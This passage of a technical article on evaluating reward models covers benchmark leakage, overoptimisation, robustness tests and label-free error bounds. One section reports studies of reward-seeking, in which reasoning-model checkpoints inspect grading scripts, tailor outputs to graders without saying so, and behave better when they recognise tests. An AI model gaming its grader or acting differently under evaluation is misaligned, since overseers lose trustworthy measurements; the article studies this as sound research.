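The result also may not fully carry over to reward-model benchmarks. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, whereas some domains of reward-model benchmarks have fewer than 200 items. Reward-model developers also select their training data from huge public collections, which gives them more ways to favour a particular benchmark, even unintentionally.

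More fundamentally, remaking a test by the same procedure detects only overfitting to particular items. If the 40M model does rely on JudgeBench's five-letter instruction, it would have the same advantage on a thousand new JudgeBench questions that contained the instruction, and the replication would not reveal the problem. The formulas have the same limit because they compare the test items with other items from the same source. To detect a model that relies on features common to a benchmark's items, researchers have to change those features, as Wang did, or test the model on another kind of data.

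### Making an archive last

Frick and colleagues can collect a new set of human votes for PPE at any time, because Chatbot Arena still has visitors. New votes would largely remove the effect of leaked items and also cover newer chatbots. A team without live voters has to limit how often it uses the human judgements it already has.

One way to protect a test set is to seal the archive, so that developers submit a model and never see the items. Wang recommends closed benchmarks for this reason. Sealing prevents direct copying only if the material was private to begin with. If exam scripts or forum posts were online before the team sealed them, a base model may already have learned them. Testing a reward model that runs on its developer's servers also sends the items to the developer. Outsiders cannot check a sealed benchmark for wrong labels.

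Developers can still learn from the scores on a sealed test set, so sealing alone does not prevent selection. The safest policy is to use each item in only one test. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a similar approach, in which scientists develop hypotheses on one set of data and confirm them on another before publication. A reward model's developers could use public benchmarks freely while building it and open the sealed set once, to test the final version. The ordinary confidence interval then applies. If the model fails, they will need another unused set to test a revised version.

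A team with 2,000 archived verdicts that expects to run four tests could split the verdicts into four sets of 500. Each score would then have a worst-case margin of 7.1 points, with 95% confidence across all four tests together. The team could instead use all 2,000 verdicts in every test and reveal only whether the model passed a threshold set in advance. Counting every possible sequence of passes and failures, four such tests can involve at most 15 different models, which gives a margin of 4.0 points.

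On these numbers, limiting the answers makes better use of a small archive than splitting it. But the developers must learn nothing except pass or fail, and that rule is hard to keep when a model has just failed and they want to see its mistakes. Splitting lets them examine each set after using it, and if one set leaks, the others are still usable. A sensible compromise is to set aside some verdicts for developers to study and have someone outside the team run pass-or-fail tests on the rest.

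## Does a good benchmark score survive optimisation against the reward model?

Suppose that 1% of a policy's outputs share a flaw, and that a reward model scores flawed outputs above all others but ranks everything else perfectly. It misranks a random pair only when exactly one of the two outputs has the flaw. That happens in 2% of pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is 98%. In best-of-100 sampling, however, it picks a flawed output whenever at least one of the 100 has the flaw, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%.

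The two figures differ because random pairs contain flawed outputs only as often as the policy produces them, while best-of-N sampling favours the highest-scoring outputs, which here are all flawed.

### How more optimisation can make outputs worse

A little optimisation would still help here. Suppose the true quality of ordinary outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a flawed output is worth 0. The expected true quality of the chosen output is the chance that none of the *N* outputs is flawed, times the expected quality of the best of *N* ordinary outputs:

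$$0.99^N \times \frac{N}{N+1}$$

| Outputs drawn (*N*) | Chance of picking a flawed output | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 32 | 28% | 0.70 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |

Quality peaks at about ten outputs. With 69 or more, the system does worse than if it picked one output at random. The reward model's score keeps rising with the number of outputs, so a team that tracked only the score would think quality was still improving.

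Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this pattern in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model, the gold reward model, in place of human preferences and optimised against another. As optimisation increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the other model's score kept rising. Many later studies use the same method because it costs less than collecting human judgements. Its weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model and may share errors with the ones under test.

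Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for the initial policy and grows as the probabilities of its outputs change. For best-of-N sampling it is approximately

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

or 1.8 for 16 outputs and 3.6 for 100.

A team can draw part of such a curve from an archive if it holds many judged outputs per prompt. Frick and colleagues did this with the correctness part of PPE, which has 32 machine-checked outputs for each prompt. They had each reward model pick from sets of 1 to 32 outputs and recorded how often the pick was correct. On the coding test, many reward models did worse with more outputs to choose from. The check needs no new labels, but it can't reveal flaws that become common only under stronger optimisation. Best-of-32 sampling would pick an output with a one-in-10,000 flaw only 0.3% of the time.

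### When errors are only noise

A reward model with many errors can still be safe to optimise against if the errors are spread evenly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work through the simplest case, in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise. Both follow a normal distribution, with variances σ<sub>q</sub>² for quality and σ<sub>z</sub>² for noise. The part of any score difference that reflects a real difference in quality is, on average,

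$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_z^2}$$

and pairwise accuracy on random pairs works out as

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\lambda}$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality, λ is one half and accuracy is 75%. An output that scores 2 points above average is then 1 point above average in true quality. More optimisation raises true quality by less than it raises the score, but true quality never falls.

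At 98% accuracy, λ is 0.996, so best-of-100 sampling would work almost as well as choosing by true quality. But the reward model in the opening example has the same accuracy and picks a flawed output 63% of the time. A team therefore can't judge from accuracy how much optimisation is safe unless it also knows where the errors are.

### Ten reward models that took turns as the truth

Wen and colleagues also tested how well accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, randomly reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations.

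They measured accuracy on RewardBench and optimised a policy on the same prompts, by best-of-N sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty. Writing *J* for the average gold score, π<sub>0</sub> for the initial policy, π for the policy optimised against the reward model under test and π* for one optimised directly against the gold model, they computed

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

This is the share of the achievable gain that the tested reward model delivered.

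Accuracy and this share had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical.) Reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different gains. How quickly overoptimisation set in also depended on the gold model. As best-of-N optimisation increased, hardly any policy's gold score fell if the gold model had trained on clean labels, but almost all fell if 15% of its training labels had been wrong.

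Wen and colleagues looked for stored pairs that would predict the outcome better. Using outputs from the policy itself, which are what the reward model will score, raised the correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-N sampling from 0.75 to 0.64.

The quality of the outputs in a pair mattered more than their source. For best-of-N sampling, the most informative pairs compared a middling output with a poor one. For PPO, they compared a very good output with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model mostly has to tell good outputs from better ones. A benchmark that pairs good outputs with obviously bad ones leaves out the comparisons that matter late in training.

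Using five outputs per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation between accuracy and the gain, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. But ranking five outputs takes more human comparisons than ranking two. For the same number of comparisons, extra outputs helped only best-of-N sampling, and the benefit soon shrank.

These correlations may not hold for other reward models. Random label reversals don't reproduce the systematic errors, such as a bias towards elaborate style, that real reward models inherit from the people or models that labelled their data. The 90 combinations also reuse the same ten models, so they provide much less information than 90 independent experiments.

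### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues used people instead of a gold model. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the original Llama model generated 16 outputs. The output that the reward model scored highest became the preferred one in a training pair, and a random lower-ranked output became the rejected one.

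They trained policies on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the preferred outputs without generating new ones during training. Over six days in September 2024, they put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena with three models that had not been trained this way and collected 12,190 votes.

The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, reached a rating of 1,216, against 1,178 for the starting model. With that gap, voters would prefer the policy to the starting model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies ended slightly below the starting model, though the differences were within the margin of error. One of the four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest reward model in the test.

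Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's success at ranking the 20 chatbots in PPE predicted almost nothing. DPO learns from individual pairs of responses, and a reward model can misjudge many of these yet still rank the chatbots correctly, because the ranking averages over thousands of prompts.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, so the benchmark was no help in choosing among the leading reward models of 2024. The result doesn't mean that a poor RewardBench score is a good sign, because Frick and colleagues had picked models that did well on the benchmark and the scores covered a narrow range.

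Frick and colleagues also tried different ways of combining each reward model's scores on six kinds of prompt, such as coding and maths. Relying on a model's weakest categories raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. Their explanation is that training can exploit a weakness in any one area, however good the reward model is elsewhere. This is plausible, but the increase is no evidence for it, because with only nine models the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The 0.77 is also probably somewhat too high, because Frick and colleagues compared many measures and reported the best.

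DPO is also a mild test because the policy learns from a fixed set of pairs. It can't try new outputs and repeat the ones that score well, as it can under PPO. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may be more prone to overoptimisation and may require different qualities in a reward model.

### More reward models, and a plateau

Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with their usefulness in best-of-16 sampling. The prompts came from seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on the seven tests.

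Scores on the Factuality domain predicted the results best. Scores on the Math domain were especially informative about maths and coding, so a team that knows its application may do better to use the relevant domain's score than the overall score.

The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Each run started from the same policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low RewardBench 2 scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60, about the same as the 60.3 of a policy trained with DPO on the same preference data.

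Some reward models broke even this loose pattern. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of models, such as a reward model built on Llama Instruct and a policy built on Tulu. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, and weakening the KL penalty didn't remove the effect. Results also fell if the reward model had trained on a different mix of prompts from those in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model, rather than use the finished reward model.

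The plateau may partly come from how they reported results. For each reward model, they gave the score of the best intermediate version of the policy over several training settings, so if a policy improved and then got worse, the reported score is close to its peak. A team that can't measure true quality would not know when to stop training and might end up well past the peak.

Ma and colleagues ran a similar check on Personalized RewardBench, with six reward models and a very small policy. A language model judged whether the outputs met each user's listed wishes. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and these judgements was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had correlations of 0.14 or less.

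Ma and colleagues have only weak evidence for their claim that their benchmark is a robust proxy for downstream performance. A random ordering of six reward models would produce a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The narrow confidence intervals they report are for each model's accuracy, so they are of little help in judging a correlation across only six models.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

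Accuracy predicts PPO results poorly partly because it ignores the size of score differences, which PPO uses. Like other policy gradient methods, PPO raises the probability of an output in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If all likely outputs get nearly the same score, training barely changes the policy.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made this precise with reward variance. For a prompt *x* and policy π, it is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own outputs:

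$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective* proves that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the rewards given to the policy's outputs, raised to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time is ten times as long. This holds however accurate the reward model is. Scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 can rank three outputs perfectly and still give the policy very little to learn from.

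To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models, treating a separate "gold" reward model as the truth. One of the six ranked all outputs exactly as the gold model did, but the researchers had squeezed its scores closer together. They first put all scores on a common scale, so that no reward model would have higher variance just because it used larger numbers.

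Training against the perfectly accurate reward model raised true quality much more slowly than training against the less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation comes from an unusual set of models, including one built to be perfectly accurate but slow to raise true quality, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other models.

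A reward model with high variance can still be overoptimised. In another experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much as it did with others. When training went on long enough, true quality levelled off sooner under an imperfect reward model than under the gold model, and sometimes fell.

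The experiments also show a danger in testing only on old outputs. One reward model, trained only on pairs from an existing dataset, got 76% of pairs right on that dataset but only 59% on the policy's outputs. Another, trained only on the policy's outputs, got 63% right on the dataset and 66% on the policy's outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the first trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own outputs, perhaps because their reward models were all trained on the same pairs and differed only in how many labels were wrong.

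A team without live evaluators can measure reward variance by sampling outputs from its policy and scoring them with each candidate reward model. It can then rule out reward models that would make training too slow. Variance depends on the policy, so the team has to measure it again for each new policy, and different policies may need different reward models. Best-of-N sampling does not require this measurement, because only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

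### Errors that help and errors that hurt

Some wrong scores can make true quality rise faster during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on this speed.

Take a policy that gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 20% of the time and bad answers otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. In the simplest version of their analysis, training pushes up each answer at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average:

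- best answer: 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016
- mediocre answer: 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284

The mediocre answer gets a push more than 17 times as strong as the best answer does. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and the best answer becomes so rare that training may take a very long time to recover it. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward drops to −0.98 and only the best answer gets a positive push, so the error lets training move directly to the best answer.

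The same mechanism makes some errors harmful even if they never cause overoptimisation. A bad answer with a middling score can slow training just as the mediocre answer does. Other errors hardly matter, such as a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, because training makes that output less likely anyway.

Shang and colleagues used this to define a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't penalise a wrong ranking if all the dispreferred outputs score below the policy's average score on that prompt. "Harm" here means harm to training progress. The measure gives no extra weight to errors that would hurt a user, so it doesn't solve the problem of rare but serious mistakes.

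Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy by training four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, again treating another reward model's scores as the truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the true gain better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the achievable gain. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and in some settings they were negative. Results were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, and when a GPT model judged the policies.

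The table compares the correlations, which are Pearson for Frick and colleagues and for Malik and colleagues, and Spearman for the rest. RLOO is an algorithm similar to PPO that uses less compute.

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | What judged the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven standard tests | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
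| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | Gold reward models | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Gold reward models | 0.61 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Gold reward model | below 0.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | LLM judge | 0.37 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | LLM judge | 0.26 |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of reward models. Results are easier to predict across 113 models ranging from poor to excellent than across a few similar ones. The larger studies also suggest that benchmarks predict the results of best-of-N sampling better than those of training. Only Frick and colleagues asked people to judge the trained policies, and they used the mildest form of training.

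### Policies that reason about their grader

In the experiments so far, optimisation simply made high-scoring outputs more common. Some recent models also reason explicitly about what will score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader prefers change its behaviour. The researchers instil contrasting beliefs about the grader in the model and test whether its behaviour changes to match.

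Good behaviour alone doesn't show why a model behaves well, which is one reason to test beliefs directly. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Nobody could have told from its training score which of the two it had learned.

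The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), covers two training checkpoints from OpenAI's o3 line of reasoning models. On tests for reward-seeking, the checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the action targeted the grader but the written reasoning didn't mention it. On some tests, the checkpoints looked for the grader itself in up to a third of samples, for example by opening the grading script.

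These tests were meant to bring out reward-seeking, so it may be much less common in ordinary use. But more than one developer's models have shown it. The paper also cites early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it.

According to Apollo Research, reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, and the resulting models may act against their developers' intentions when they believe this earns more reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* adds that training that rewards a model for exploiting its grader can also increase reward-seeking.

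Optimising a policy against a reward model can break the connection between what people valued in the past and the signs the reward model uses to recognise it. Suppose that in an archive of research summaries, writers who cited page numbers had usually checked them. A reward model trained or tested on the archive may treat page numbers as a sign of care and nearly always be right. But a policy can learn to invent page numbers because they score well. The reward model would then be less accurate on the new summaries, even though its accuracy on the archive hasn't changed.

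Testing the policy before release may not catch this either. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. If a policy recognises the test prompts, it may produce better outputs on them than it does in use.

### Ruling out exploitable errors

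A correlation across many reward models helps a team pick one that will probably be useful on average. To rule out a flaw like the one in the opening example, the team needs a limit on how often a bad output can score well, and that limit has to hold under optimisation.

For best-of-N sampling there is a simple one. If a share *p* of the policy's outputs is dangerous, the chance of picking a dangerous output is at most

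$$1-(1-p)^N \le Np$$

no matter how bad the reward model is, because there has to be a dangerous output among the *N*. Suppose people have judged 1,000 random outputs from this policy and found none dangerous. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of its outputs are dangerous, so best-of-16 sampling would return a dangerous one at most 4.7% of the time. For best-of-100 sampling the limit is 26%.

Lowering the limit for best-of-100 sampling to 1% would take about 30,000 archived verdicts with no dangerous output. A live evaluator could establish the same limit by checking 300 outputs that the reward model picked and finding none dangerous. The archive needs 100 times as many because 30,000 random outputs make only 300 groups of 100, and only the winner of each group would reach a user.

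PPO has no such built-in limit. Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence, but even a small divergence leaves room for a rare flaw to become common. If a flaw occurs in one output in 10,000, best-of-100 sampling would return it at most 1% of the time. In the worst case, a policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-100 sampling (3.6) would produce it 47% of the time, by moving probability onto flawed outputs without changing the relative probabilities of the other outputs.

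Training reaches that worst case only if the policy comes across the flaw and the reward model scores it highly. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores for sufficiently rare outputs barely affect the result, but this guarantee weakens quickly with longer training. If the vectors that represent the outputs in their model have length 1, an output must start out about 22,000 times rarer for each extra unit of training time to stay within the guarantee. The proof also covers only a simplified policy with a single prompt. It therefore offers little reassurance about a long training run, though it doesn't show that rare errors will cause trouble there.

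Some developers have avoided the problem by not using a learned reward model where they can check answers in other ways. According to the report on DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), R1's developers left neural reward models out of its large-scale reasoning training because they had found that such models may suffer from reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly without doing the task well. They also rejected models that score each reasoning step, partly because those would need repeated retraining.

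A team with only archived judgements can't retrain its reward model on people's verdicts on the new flaws, so it has to limit optimisation. With 1,000 clean verdicts and a tolerance of 5% dangerous outputs, it could use best-of-17 sampling, which has a KL divergence of 1.9. To get the same guarantee from KL divergence alone, a policy trained with PPO would have to keep its divergence below 0.095.

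## How can a reward model be tested on unfamiliar outputs without new human labels?

The better of two English summaries should still be the better one in French translation. A team can therefore translate a stored pair, keep the original human verdict, and test its reward model on outputs that look new. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, using a small public reward model and English summaries that people had compared. They machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results. In the table, calibration error is the average difference between the reward model's predicted chance of being right and how often it was right.

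| What they translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Source texts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the source texts lowered it by only 2. The model depended more on familiar outputs than on familiar prompts.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the texts. When the summaries were lightly damaged, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. Its confidence also fell under heavy damage, and it was better calibrated than on the original summaries. A reward model that abstains when its confidence is low would therefore detect gibberish more easily than slightly unusual outputs. The heavily damaged pairs are weaker evidence, though, because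 the original human judgements may no longer apply to them.

They then tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using a measure that is high when both outputs score low:

$$-\log\left(e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}\right)$$

A measure of unfamiliarity based on the reward model's scores distinguished pairs with translated summaries from English pairs 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. However, Bradley–Terry training lets the level of the scores vary between prompts, and this affects the measure. Adding 5 to both scores in a pair lowers it by 5 without changing which summary the reward model prefers. Even a perfect detector would show only that a pair is unfamiliar, not that the reward model misjudged it, and the model was still right on about two-thirds of the translated summaries.

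Later work found that the size of the loss depends on how a reward model computes its score. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), implicit reward models lose up to 7% in accuracy when a different policy writes the outputs. An implicit reward model has no separate scoring layer. Its score measures how much more likely an output has become since training began:

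$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π is the trained language model, π<sub>ref</sub> is usually the same model before training, and β is a constant.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and ordinary reward models from six language models, using the same data and loss. The implicit ones were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated outputs, but about as accurate or better on maths and code, which were new subjects for both kinds. Razin and colleagues explain that implicit reward models rely more on particular words, so training one to score an output higher can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or lower it. A team therefore can't assume that a reward model that is accurate on new subjects will also be accurate on new wording.

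### Reward models that tie on the held-out test

In that comparison, the implicit reward models often did worse on ordinary held-out pairs too, so a standard test would have given some warning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe a case where a standard test gives no warning. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then made five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models of each size.

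The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet in best-of-16 sampling, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different outputs more than half the time. Each also scored the other's choices well below the scores the other had given them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one of the reward models, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs differed even more.

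Many reward models can fit the same training data and get similar held-out scores, yet behave differently on new outputs. This problem is called underspecification. Choosing the model with the highest held-out score doesn't help if the scores differ by less than the margin of error.

More recent studies change more than the seed. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained reward models on the same small dataset and found that changing only the base model produced large differences in performance. *GRAM* compared scalar and generative reward models trained on the same data and found that the generative ones generalised better.

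### Rewriting the outputs

Translation is one of many changes that should not affect which of two outputs is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of rewrite to RewardBench and tested ten of the benchmark's top reward models. Some rewrites follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text or adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise, with typing errors, paraphrases by Llama 3 70B, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back.

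A third group of changes targets particular subjects. For code, Wu and colleagues renamed variables and removed spaces, or added the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the wrong one. In maths, they found that every right answer in RewardBench appeared in a box and every wrong one under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%, which suggests that some reward models relied partly on the format.

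Accuracy fell for large and small reward models, and for scalar and generative ones. The scalar model that ranked first of seven in accuracy on the original pairs ranked lower on 18 of the 28 rewrites. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same rewrites to test reward models built from several Gemma and Qwen base models.

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models of their own, one in the standard way and another with an extra penalty for scoring an output *y* and its paraphrase *ỹ* differently. With *s* as the human score, the second model's loss was

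$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The table gives accuracy before and after rewriting, averaged over all the rewrites that apply to each section.

| RewardBench section | Standard: before | Standard: after | With penalty: before | With penalty: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
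| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

These averages include some deliberately hostile rewrites. Paraphrasing alone cost the standard model 5 points on Chat and 12 on Safety.

The rewrites must not change which output is better, and Wu and colleagues checked this by hand only on a small scale. Paraphrasing is risky when a single word makes an answer wrong, as in RM-Bench's pair about quantum superposition and entanglement. Applying the same change to both outputs helps, because any loss of style then affects both.

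### What a changed verdict proves

Wu and colleagues used RewardBench's labels to compute accuracy, but a team can count changed verdicts without any labels. Suppose each pair has one better output and rewriting doesn't change which one it is. If the reward model's verdict changes, exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong. If the verdict stays the same, both are right or both are wrong. Let *f* be the share of pairs with changed verdicts, *b* the share on which both verdicts are wrong, and *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> the error rates before and after rewriting. Then

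$$e_1+e_2 = f+2b$$

Since *b* can be anything from 0 to 1−*f*, the average of the two error rates satisfies

$$\frac{f}{2} \le \frac{e_1+e_2}{2} \le 1-\frac{f}{2}$$

The same formula applies to two reward models judging the same pairs. If they disagree on 30% of pairs that have a right answer, their error rates sum to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more of those pairs. Their average error rate could be as high as 85%. If they never disagree, their average error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because they could both be right or both be wrong on every pair.

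The range is always centred on 50%, because swapping the right and wrong answers throughout would leave the number of disagreements unchanged. Counting disagreements therefore can't distinguish two good reward models from two that are wrong whenever the good ones are right. These checks can show that a reward model makes too many errors, but not that it makes few.

The lower bound can also be well below the true average error rate. On Chat, the standard reward model's error rates were 6.4% before rewriting and 21.7% after, an average of 14.1%. Given those rates, between 15.3% and 28.1% of the verdicts must have changed. A team that saw only the changes could have inferred a lower bound of between 7.7% and 14.1% on the average error rate, depending on how many verdicts changed.

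This lower bound may need correcting, because some pairs have no better output and some rewrites change which output is better. If such cases make up 10% of pairs and 30% of verdicts change, the error rates on the original and rewritten pairs sum to at least 20% rather than 30%. All the errors might also be on the rewritten pairs. Those errors matter less if no user or policy would produce such a rewrite, although a policy under optimisation could learn to write flattering comments in its code.

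Rewording a prompt can also reveal a reward model's errors without new human labels. Zhou and Li gave each prompt in RMGAP three equivalent wordings. If a reward model ranks the same answers differently under two of them, at least one ranking must be wrong.

Transitivity is a weaker test, and it applies only to pairwise judges, because a scalar reward model's rankings are always transitive. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of those verdicts is wrong, assuming the outputs have a true order. But a judge that guesses at random produces such a cycle in only a quarter of triples, so the test would show only that its error rate is at least 8%, when the true rate is 50%.

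### Looking for the sharpest disagreements

Rewriting starts from existing pairs, whereas a search for disagreements between reward models can use any new outputs. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models this way in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They took 1,000 prompts from a pool built from six public tests and rewritten to be harder. They collected five answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models, which gave 10,000 possible pairs of answers.

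They rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and answers *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, they measured disagreement by the difference in score gaps:

$$\Big|\big[r_A(a_1)-r_A(a_2)\big]-\big[r_B(a_1)-r_B(a_2)\big]\Big|$$

For each of the 45 combinations of two reward models, they kept the ten pairs with the largest values, or 450 pairs in total. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, then decided which answer was better in each pair. They computed a ranking from the number of times each reward model beat each of the others.

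The method is only partly label-free, because a person or a model still has to settle the disputes. Luo and colleagues asked three language-processing researchers to judge 200 of the pairs, and their majority agreed with Claude on 94.5% of them. This is good evidence that Claude was a suitable judge for these pairs, but a team with no evaluators available could not have obtained it.

The rankings barely changed over five runs with different prompts and models, whereas rankings from ten randomly chosen pairs per combination varied much more. Choosing pairs at random takes more labels because the two reward models agree on many of them, and those pairs can't show which model is better.

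Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2, came last of the ten reward models. It agreed with Claude on 24.9% of its disputed pairs, while the winner, an older Skywork model, agreed on 91.6%. These rates compare the models with each other and don't estimate their accuracy. When two models choose opposite answers, one of them must agree with Claude, so the ten rates average almost exactly 50%, and they would average about 50% even if all ten models were excellent.

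Luo and colleagues take the new ranking as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate some reward models. But QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which came second, had done barely better than guessing on PPE's human votes. The competition's ranking therefore conflicts with human votes as well as with RewardBench 2.

One possible reason is that extreme disputes are unrepresentative. Suppose that reward model A is wrong on 2% of pairs and has its widest score gaps on those pairs, while B is wrong on 10% by narrow gaps. Most of the ten sharpest disputes will then be A's errors, and B will win despite making five times as many errors overall. The result could still be useful for best-of-N sampling, which tends to select high-scoring mistakes, but it would be a poor measure of accuracy on ordinary pairs. Rescaling can also distort the comparison, because one extreme score can shrink all of a reward model's other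 gaps.

A team with only archived judgements can run the same search inside its archive. It would pick the stored pairs on which its candidate reward models differ most and use the archived judgements to check which models are right. For new outputs, the search still shows on which subjects and styles the reward models differ, and the team can avoid using the reward models there.

### Errors that reward models share

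With three reward models, a team can get a single estimate instead of a range by assuming that their errors are independent. If *d* is the share of pairs on which two of them disagree, independence implies

$$1-2d = (1-2e_A)(1-2e_B)$$

If three reward models are each better than guessing, and any two of them disagree on 30% of output pairs, each must have an error rate of about 18%. This calculation needs no labels, but it fails if the models make the same mistakes.

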